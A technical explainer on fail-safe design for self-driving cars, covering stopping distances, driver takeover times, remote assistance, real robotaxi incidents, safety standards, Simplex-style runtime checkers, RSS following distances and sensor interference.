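A watchdog can detect that a computer has stopped responding within about 100 milliseconds, but wrong outputs take longer to confirm. If a car at 30 m/s processes ten frames a second and waits for three bad frames in a row, it travels 9 metres before it switches to the backup. The switch itself adds little delay if the backup is already running.

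There is no time after a fault to test every sensor, brake and power supply, so the car needs a record of their condition that it keeps up to date during normal driving. The record also determines how fast the car may continue. It has to be able to stop within the distance d at which its remaining sensors reliably detect an obstacle:

v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. Suppose a fault leaves the car with only a camera that is reliable up to 60 metres. With a delay of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the highest speed that satisfies the formula is 20 m/s (72 km/h). A car travelling at 30 m/s would have to slow down at once, even if it could otherwise continue to the next exit.

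The main options after a failure at 30 m/s require the backup to work for very different lengths of time. The figures for pulling over assume that the car takes five seconds to find a gap and five to change lanes, then brakes gently.

| Manoeuvre | Time | Distance | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm stop in lane (4 m/s²) | 7.5 s | 113 m | Brakes, steering and a stored path |
| Gentle stop in lane (2 m/s²) | 15 s | 225 m | Also forward sensing and lane detection |
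| Pull over across one lane | 25 s | 525 m | Also side and rear sensing, and a planner |
| Drive to an exit 3 km away at 20 m/s | at least 2.5 min | 3 km | Nearly everything, at reduced speed |

The Sony Honda computer plans a path five seconds ahead, which would be 150 metres at a steady 30 m/s. A firm stop fits within that distance, so a car could in principle follow the stored path to a standstill with no working cameras, but it could not react to anything new on the way. A gentle stop needs more distance than the stored path covers, so the backup has to find the lane itself.

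Stopping in lane ends the manoeuvre soonest but can leave the car in fast traffic. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 101 metres to stop. If the stationary car is just beyond a bend, that driver may not see it in time. Pulling over avoids this danger, but it takes more than three times as long as a firm stop and depends on more sensors. It makes sense to stop in lane only when the surviving equipment can't pull the car over reliably.

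The energy needed is small. A 100-watt backup computer uses 0.7 watt-hours in 25 seconds. The brake and steering motors are harder to power because they draw high currents in short bursts, which a cold or worn backup battery may not be able to supply.

After stopping, the car should apply the parking brake, which holds without electricity. It should also switch on its hazard lights and let passengers out when it is safe. It needs to stay still until it can determine that moving again won't hurt anyone.

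### How long drivers take to resume control

A Level 3 car can hand over to its driver, but the driver may be reading or watching a film. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually recognise that input by a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

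An earlier analysis of 520 cases found average takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses 519 averages from the same research, only one of which exceeds 8.7 seconds.

Those values are group averages, which hide the slowest drivers. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would need about 8 seconds. The distributions also tend to have a long tail of slow responses. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites results from Eriksson and Stanton, who measured times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when the handover was not urgent.

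Takeover times also depend on the conditions of the test. Young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, far below the typical result in research studies. Those drivers may well have been watching the road and expecting to intervene, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

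People also respond faster when they have less time. In a test at 120 km/h, drivers took 2.10 seconds on average when the car gave them 5 seconds' warning and 2.89 when it gave them 7. Hurried drivers tend to overreact, however, so their faster response does not make the shorter warning safe. Liang and colleagues compared experiments whose recommended warnings ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended warning was 6 seconds longer than the takeover time, which gave drivers time to understand the scene and steer or brake properly. Very long warnings add little safety, and drivers may treat them as false alarms.

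The risk of hitting the vehicle ahead often keeps rising after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems on real roads, and examined 2,031 in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For each, they calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these events, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

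Some of this is unavoidable, since drivers step in because a gap is closing, and it keeps closing until the brakes take effect. These drivers were also supposed to be watching the road, and most likely intervened unprompted. Even so, the results are a good reason to keep automatic emergency braking active after the driver takes over.

If a Level 3 car gives a 10-second warning and then takes 15 seconds to stop gently, its backup has to steer, brake and watch the road for about 25 seconds while the car travels 525 metres. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have taken over just as the car stopped. If the car pulls over instead, the backup has to work for about 35 seconds. A backup designed around the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would not last long enough for the slowest drivers, who need it most.

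Even a Level 2 system needs some protection against sudden loss of steering. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is travelling at 30 m/s in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, on a bend with a radius of 1 kilometre. If the steering straightens, the car reaches the lane line after about 1.3 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel can probably prevent this. If the system allows the driver to let go of the wheel, backup steering should last at least a few seconds.

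### What remote staff can do

Robotaxi companies employ people who help cars remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work, and their replies indicate that this help is useful mainly when a car has already stopped or can wait.

Waymo's staff can suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car does the driving. Waymo told the senator in its letter that the total time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds", and the car usually resolves the question itself before an answer arrives. A car at 30 m/s travels 150 metres in five seconds, so remote advice can't prevent an imminent collision. Waymo also has a tool for prompting a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h), though by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less,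 and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

These tools can clear a stranded car from the road, but they need a computer in the car to receive the command and pass it to the brakes and steering. If the main computer has failed and the backup can only stop the car, someone may have to collect it.

The radio link can also slow down or fail. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, May Mobility's one-way delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo and the robotaxi company Zoox also said their cars can pull over without a connection. The companies gave no test results to show how reliably their vehicles do this.

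A car that can park without help after losing its connection may need remote staff to complete a trip, but it does not depend on them for safety. Markey's office argues that such stops show how much the cars depend on remote staff. Its criticism of secrecy is stronger, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene.

Remote help can also introduce errors. US crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The car followed this advice, although Waymo's cars can reject bad advice.

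Staffing also limits how quickly cars can get remote help. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. If 1,000 cars requested help at once and each answer took 20 seconds, the workers would need nearly five minutes to answer them all.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. She survived with injuries.

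Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. But after the robotaxi itself hit her, it classified the impact as a side collision, so its software directed the car to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes that decision to the car misjudging where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and its own position.

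These findings include no evidence of a broken chip. A second computer with the same software and sensor data would most likely have classified the impact the same way. A simpler backup programmed to clear the lane after a crash could also have dragged her. The recall notice, as quoted by NHTSA, describes the defect as an "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary". The recall covered software that had run on 950 vehicles.

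A sensor that detects a person under the car could have helped, as could a rule that the car stay still after any impact until it or a remote worker has ruled out an injured person nearby. This rule would leave more cars blocking a lane after minor knocks, which is worth accepting at city speeds but harder to justify on a motorway.

### San Francisco's power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation that requests piled up, and some cars waited on already congested streets.

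*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A summary from SFCTA, the county transportation authority, instead gives more than 1,500 stalled cars. The count of stoppages is more plausible, because one car can stop several times and Waymo's whole fleet in six cities was only about twice that size. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

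The cars' computers were running, so a backup chip would not have helped. The problem was that many cars needed a confirmation step at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, but Waymo attributed the problem to the backlog of confirmation requests and did not say how much poor connections contributed.

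Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This shortens the queue but relies more on each car's decisions, and it doesn't help when a car waits for some other reason. A time limit would also be useful, so that a car that gets no answer within, say, 30 seconds could move to the kerb if the way is clear.

Clearing the streets was difficult because some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff may have to free cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car separately. San Francisco also complained in a filing to the state regulator that its emergency dispatchers faced long waits and slow responses.

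### Stops and missed stops in 2026

On March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", and an officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Some stopped in the fast lanes of busy highways. Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) reported that passengers waited up to 90 minutes and that witnesses saw at least three accidents. Police reported no injuries.

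The hundred stoppages in one evening must have had a common cause, because random hardware faults are too rare. Even if each car's computer failed at 10,000 FIT, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving at once would have about one failure every 100 hours. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had returned to parts of Wuhan and that Baidu had still not published the cause.

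If the lost connection was the cause, a backup chip with the same rule would also have stopped the cars. The cars would have needed a rule that let them keep driving on their own computers until they reached a safe place. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle a lost connection this way, without relying on remote staff.

A car can also run out of charge. After the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic, and some lost power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A second computer can't help when the battery is empty, and would drain it slightly faster. A car in a long queue therefore has to keep enough charge to leave the road. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft UN rules, notes that they require no report when a car completes its stop in an unsafe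 location, so official records may miss some of these stops.

In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls because its cars had kept moving when they should have stopped. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles. Some cars had entered closed motorway lanes, and others had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the filings came days after California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. An identical backup computer would probably have made the same mistakes. A fallback computer could have stopped the cars, but only if something else on board had recognised that the main computer was wrong.

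## Checking a network that is wrong though nothing is broken

A driving computer's errors are hardest to recognise when every component works as designed. In an example from Nascimento and colleagues, an insect was on the lens of a rear camera, and the software that combined the camera images into an all-round view showed a giant fly that seemed to block the surroundings. The camera had recorded what was on its lens and the chip had calculated correctly, so checks for flipped bits would have found nothing, and a second chip running the same software would have produced the same image.

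Some of these errors are also hard to notice in testing. In the researchers' simulated crossings, blind areas and errors in an object's angle significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in perceived positions reduced the smallest gap between vehicles but didn't significantly increase collisions, so a test that counts only crashes could miss it.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

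Each car in a robotaxi fleet has its own computer, but they all run much the same software, so separate computers can make the same mistake. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active roadworks. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

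Six Waymo cars in Phoenix had already driven past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events and recalled all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway trips. On June 16 it began installing new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on June 25.

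The fix was not enough. Rivers reports that Waymo's November recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. He cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 and another that apparently tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Route 101 closure to November 5, but KQED puts it in the following week, which better fits the three incidents on November 9.

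Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covers only California. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company announced the recall on November 20. Ten days later, its only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways. California will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has an effective fix.

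None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, but the sample is small. Even if one in five such entries led to a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 11.

### How ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 treat such errors

ISO 26262 deals with faults, so it barely covers a system that works as designed and still drives into roadworks. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this problem under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse by people.

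The standard distinguishes insufficient performance, such as a network failing to recognise a row of cones, from an insufficient specification, such as planning rules that let the car drive between cones it has recognised to avoid a lesser danger. Waymo names both possibilities in its report. They need different remedies, since more training images of cones won't correct a wrong priority.

Developers using ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous:

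| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by testing | Change the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown | No action needed | Search for them in simulation and on the road |

The aim is to make both the known and unknown groups of hazardous scenarios small enough to accept. Developers can't count the unknown ones directly, so they estimate the remaining danger from how rarely new ones turn up. After April 2026, closed freeways were clearly a known hazard for Waymo. But a sign on a ramp, a gap in a row of cones and a line of slow police cars all mean that the road ahead is closed, and they look very different, so fixing how a car handles one doesn't necessarily fix how it handles the others. ISO 21448 recognises restricting use, such as keeping the cars off freeways, as a legitimate measure.

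ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive requirements for a network from the safety requirements of the whole car, then use the network requirements to set requirements for the training and test data. For instance, if the network has to recognise cones at night in the rain, the data must contain enough correctly labelled scenes of that kind, and the developer must keep the test scenes out of training.

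The specification also covers monitoring after release and safeguards outside the network, such as a separate checker. The developer has to propose and justify a limit on how often the network may miss a pedestrian or a cone, because the specification sets no general limit.

### The Simplex design

A common design for such a checker is called Simplex. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed it for control systems, and it combines a capable but unproven controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. In a car, it works as follows:

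1. The neural network proposes a steering, throttle or brake command.
2. A simple controller stands by with a safe action, such as braking in the lane.
3. A monitor predicts where the car will be if it follows the network for one more step.
4. If the simple controller could still bring the car to safety from there, the network keeps control. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.
5. The network gets control back only when the car has regained a comfortable margin, so that the two controllers don't alternate rapidly.

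A car whose simple controller responds after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 60 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If a stationary obstacle is 100 metres ahead, the monitor can leave the network in control, since the network may be about to brake or change lanes. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the gap falls below 60 metres. It only has to check whether a safe manoeuvre is still possible, without analysing the network's reasons for its actions.

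*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two working examples. The first balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Its state x is made up of two angles and their rates of change. The monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that weights the four values. If the index is below 1, the simple controller can still recover the pendulum. With only one angle and a limit of 10 degrees, the index would be (angle/10)², so 5 degrees would give 0.25.

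When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pendulum, and returned control to the network once the index fell below 0.1. The monitor also switches if the network's answer is late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete pass took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond limit.

The researchers left out the prediction in step 3 and checked only the current state. A single bad command could therefore have pushed the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacted. This never happened in their tests, partly because they had defined the recoverable region conservatively, but a car's monitor should not rely on that.

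The second example is closer to driving. A network drove a small rover along a corridor, while the monitor used lidar distances to the front and both sides. As the rover neared an obstacle, the simple controller limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed of 3 m/s, the rover stopped before a wall. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command followed within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still completed the course.

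These tests are evidence that the switching mechanism works at walking pace. They are weaker evidence about perception in traffic, because a bare corridor contains little that a lidar could misinterpret. Even there, Nesti and colleagues had to keep the side zones small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the two-metre-wide corridor. The network and the monitor also shared one chip. A hypervisor, a program that divides a chip between isolated operating systems, protected the monitor from software errors on the network's side, but not from a failure of the chip.

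### A checker that detects obstacles by their shape

A car's monitor has to know where the obstacles are, and if it gets that information from the network it is checking, it will miss whatever the network misses. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the same researchers who wrote the next study, therefore finds obstacles with a conventional program that groups lidar points by their geometry. The program doesn't need to recognise what an object is. Its designers could prove that it detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy:

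y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the lidar and the program. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the checker would be certain to detect an object 0.7 metres high, about the size of a large traffic cone, at up to 50 metres. With the same half-second delay and braking as before, a car can stop within 50 metres from about 18 m/s (65 km/h). For an object only 0.3 metres high, the guaranteed distance is 10 metres and the highest safe speed is about 7 m/s (26 km/h). The smallest object the car must not hit therefore determines how fast it can drive with the guarantee.

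Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, even to objects that are merely close to the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this needless braking by letting the checker use the lane markings the network detects. The checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores obstacles elsewhere.

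Safety engineers normally forbid a checker from using outputs of the network it supervises. But Bansal and colleagues worked out that a checker can safely use an output that neither feeds into the network's obstacle detection nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition, but a processing step that prepares data for obstacle detection doesn't, because an error there could mislead both the network and the checker.

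The exception has a price if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f1 be the probability that a lane error leads to a dangerous plan, f2 the same probability for an obstacle error, and f3 the probability that a lane error misleads the checker. The probability of a dangerous plan is then:

| Design | Formula | If f1 = 0.5, f2 = 0.8, f3 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f1 + f2 − f1f2 | 0.9 |
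| Checker that uses lane markings | f1 + f2f3 − f1f2f3 | 0.7 |
| Fully separate checker | f1 | 0.5 |

The researchers treat such double errors as outside the guarantee of either design. That is easier to accept if they are rare, but lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data. Low sun could blind a camera to the lane line and the car ahead at the same moment. The condition for using an output rules out one function causing an error in the other, but it doesn't rule out a common cause like this.

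In the first simulated experiment, the driving network failed to react to a parked obstacle in its lane. To create this error, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without a checker and stopped every time with either checker.

In the second experiment, the obstacle stood in the next lane and posed no direct danger. The fully separate checker braked the car to a halt so often that it finished only one run in ten, while the checker that used lane markings let it finish seven in ten. The car hit nothing with either checker, but the completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone.

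A checker can also report the obstacle to the planner so that the planner can look for another path before the checker forces a stop. In a separate simulator, this allowed the car to complete 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its lane. The planner succeeded when it began changing lanes before the car reached the braking zone.

The safety guarantee depends more on the proof than on these few runs. The proof holds only if the sensors work, the lane markings are correct, and obstacles either stand still or move away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The simulated roads were clear, dry and empty of other traffic.

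### A safe distance from moving traffic

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) provides a rule for vehicles that move. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap d is:

d = vr × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (vr + a × ρ)²/(2b) − vf²/(2B)

- vr is the speed of the rear car, which is the one applying the rule.
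- vf is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking that the rear car is sure to apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking expected from the car in front.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

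Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s², B is 8 m/s² and the response time is 0.5 seconds. During the response time, the rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the car in front needs 25. The safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. With a response time of 0.2 seconds, the gap is 4.1 + 53.0 − 25, or about 32 metres. A car whose computer responds 0.3 seconds sooner can follow 11 metres closer at the same level of safety.

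The assumed braking affects the gap even more. If the rear car can be assumed to brake at 8 m/s², the gap for a half-second response falls from 43 metres to 14. A developer who assumes good tyres on a dry road will get a gap that is too short on a wet one. But if the car always allows for the worst case, other drivers will keep moving into the space ahead of it.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the car to brake at a rate of at least b after the response time, until the gap is safe again. A monitor can use this as its switching rule, leaving the network in control while the gap is large enough. Other RSS rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places with a restricted view.

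RSS can catch a reckless plan, but it can't correct sensor errors, so its guarantee holds only if the inputs are right. If the sensors report 22 m/s for a car ahead that is travelling at 20, the calculated gap is about 5 metres too short. If they miss the car altogether, RSS calculates no gap for it.

### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

Another kind of monitor estimates whether the network is likely to be wrong. One method is to detect scenes that differ from the training data. An image classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and if even the highest is low, the image may be unfamiliar. But networks often give one answer a high probability even when the image is unlike any in the training data.

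ODIN, a method that Liang, Li and Srikant presented in 2018, rescales the network's scores and slightly alters the image to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly. In their test with small photographs, with the alarm set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar images, the simple method missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones and ODIN missed 4.3%.

This is a large improvement for a laboratory benchmark, but in a car that processes ten frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average. The unfamiliar photographs also came from a different collection than the familiar ones, so telling the two apart was easier than telling an ordinary lane from one closed by roadworks.

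In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested a related idea on simulated driving. They trained a second network to reconstruct images of normal driving, and treated a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. This monitor predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead. Six seconds is enough time to slow down or stop, but the car would still need other protection because the monitor missed almost a quarter of failures.

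A developer can estimate uncertainty by training several networks and comparing their answers. If five networks put an obstacle at 39 to 41 metres, the distance is probably about right, but if their answers range from 15 to 60 metres, the car should slow down. Running five full networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, and networks trained on the same recordings may give the same wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues note that such methods can flag unreliable outputs but give no firm guarantee.

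These alarms are better suited to slowing the car than to triggering an emergency stop. With a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², slowing from 20 to 10 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 60 metres to 17.5. A false alarm then delays the trip, usually with no other harm.

### Checkers beside end-to-end models

End-to-end models make a separate checker more important because they may not produce a list of detected objects that engineers can inspect. The Sony Honda computer checks its end-to-end path against the route and the traffic rules. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a similar arrangement for the company's Alpamayo models, in which a conventional driving program runs in parallel with the end-to-end model. A separate evaluator lets the model drive when confidence that the result is safe is high, and otherwise hands control to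 the conventional program.

This follows the Simplex pattern, except that the fallback can continue the trip. The evaluator is the hardest part. If it accepts the model's output too readily, the conventional program never takes over when it could help, and if it is too cautious, the car seldom benefits from the better model. A trade show presentation is not evidence of how often the evaluator chooses correctly.

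Mobileye calls its version primary, guardian and fallback. The primary system proposes a path, the guardian judges whether it is acceptable, and the fallback supplies another path if it isn't. This solves a problem with majority voting, since three driving programs may propose three different but equally safe paths. The arrangement tolerates an error in any one part:

| Part that is wrong | What happens |
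|---|---|
| Primary | The guardian rejects its path, and the car follows the fallback |
| Guardian | It rejects a good path, and the car follows the fallback, which is also good |
| Fallback | The guardian accepts the primary's path, so the car doesn't use the fallback |

Two simultaneous errors can still cause a crash, for example if the primary system and the guardian both fail to detect the same pedestrian. Mobileye's separate camera and radar-lidar channels should make this less likely, but how much less depends on how often both channels fail in the same conditions.

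### Blind checkers and needless braking

The main objection to all these designs is that the checker also has to perceive the road. It will miss whatever the network misses if it uses the network's perception, but a simpler system of its own will often detect danger where there is none. The experiments with *Synergistic Simplex* support the concern about false alarms, since the fully separate checker stopped nine cars out of ten for an obstacle in another lane.

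False alarms are a bigger problem when real dangers are rare. Suppose a network overlooks a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and a checker catches nearly every such error but also brakes unnecessarily once in 100 hours. The checker causes about 100 needless stops for each collision it prevents, and on a motorway some of those stops could cause collisions. To cause only one needless stop per prevented collision, a checker running at ten frames a second could raise only one false alarm in 360 million frames.

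Defenders of checkers can reply that a checker has an easier task than the network. It only has to establish whether something solid is in the way, not whether that object is a cyclist or a motorcyclist. A lidar program can do this without training data, so it won't share a gap in the network's training. A checker can also respond in stages, as the rover and the lane-aware checker did, by slowing down for a doubtful detection and braking hard only for a clear one.

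Waiting for several frames to agree also removes many brief false alarms. But waiting for three more frames at ten frames a second delays the response by 0.3 seconds, which lengthens the safe gap in the RSS example by 11 metres. Waiting also does little against persistent false alarms, such as those caused by a cloud of steam.

These replies work for obstacles that the network misses. They don't help much with false detections, because a checker that can only add braking won't stop the car from braking for a shadow. To overrule the network there, the checker has to confirm that the road is clear, which is harder than detecting something solid in the way.

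Simple checkers can also miss the danger in the closed freeway lanes, because they leave out knowledge such as what the cones mean. A lane behind a row of cones may be empty, and the gap between two cones may be wide enough for a car. A geometric obstacle detector would then detect a clear path, and the distance to the traffic ahead would satisfy RSS.

A checker for this case would need its own source of information about closures. Since the spring, Waymo has used operational measures to identify planned roadworks. These measures help even if the car's network overlooks a sign, but they can't cover a closure that police have just set up. A lidar program could detect regularly spaced objects the height of a cone and stop the car from crossing the line they form. But the cars in May may have crossed such a line to avoid another hazard, so an absolute ban could force a car into a collision.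 The rule would need an exception for emergencies, and the checker would then have to determine whether the emergency was real.

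## Interference with sensors: glare, crosstalk, jamming and spoofing

The safety proof for *Synergistic Simplex* assumes that the car's sensors work, and the RSS distance rule assumes that they report the right speeds. Low sun, another car's radar or a laser beside the road can make these assumptions false without damaging the sensors. The network and its checker may then both process the data correctly, but the data itself is wrong.

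Jamming drowns out the signal a sensor needs, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. Other road users can accidentally cause similar effects, called crosstalk or mutual interference.

| Sensor | Accidental causes | Deliberate causes | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low sun, fog, dust, flashing lights | A strong lamp or laser | Washed-out or low-contrast images |
| Radar | Other cars' radars | Jamming, false echoes | More noise, or ghost objects |
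| Lidar | Fog, spray, other lidars | Laser pulses, radio waves | Missing, displaced or invented points |
| Satellite positioning | Tunnels, reflections from buildings | Jamming, false satellite signals | No position, or a wrong one |

### Cameras in sun and fog

When direct sunlight pushes a group of camera pixels to their maximum value, a white lorry and the sky behind it look the same, and software cannot recover the difference from that frame. With printed and projected patterns, the camera records the image correctly but the network misreads it.

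Fog removes contrast gradually. If V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5%, the share of contrast left at distance d is:

e^(−3d/V)

With a visibility of 100 metres, a vehicle 50 metres ahead keeps 22% of its contrast. The safest response is to slow down until the car can stop within the distance its cameras still cover. The computer must first detect that its cameras are impaired.

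The main issue in a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving is how the system handles conditions that impair its cameras, such as sun glare. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). It covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras and had not given drivers enough time to react. In one of these crashes, in Arizona in November 2023, a Model Y killed a woman who had left her car to help direct traffic in sun glare. Tesla says it has since updated its camera hardware and software.

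The investigation links nine crashes to glare, fog or airborne dust. The crash rate in such conditions is unknown because the distance driven in them is unknown. NHTSA also found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

*NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, 2026) reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on July 2, 2026, with answers due August 12. One request concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had announced in May 2021 that it would remove the front radar from the Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the warning for degraded operation from red to yellow and removed its sound. A less noticeable warning could delay the driver's takeover.

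The investigation appears to still be open. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) described it as under way on December 5, 2026, but the article is labeled as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence.

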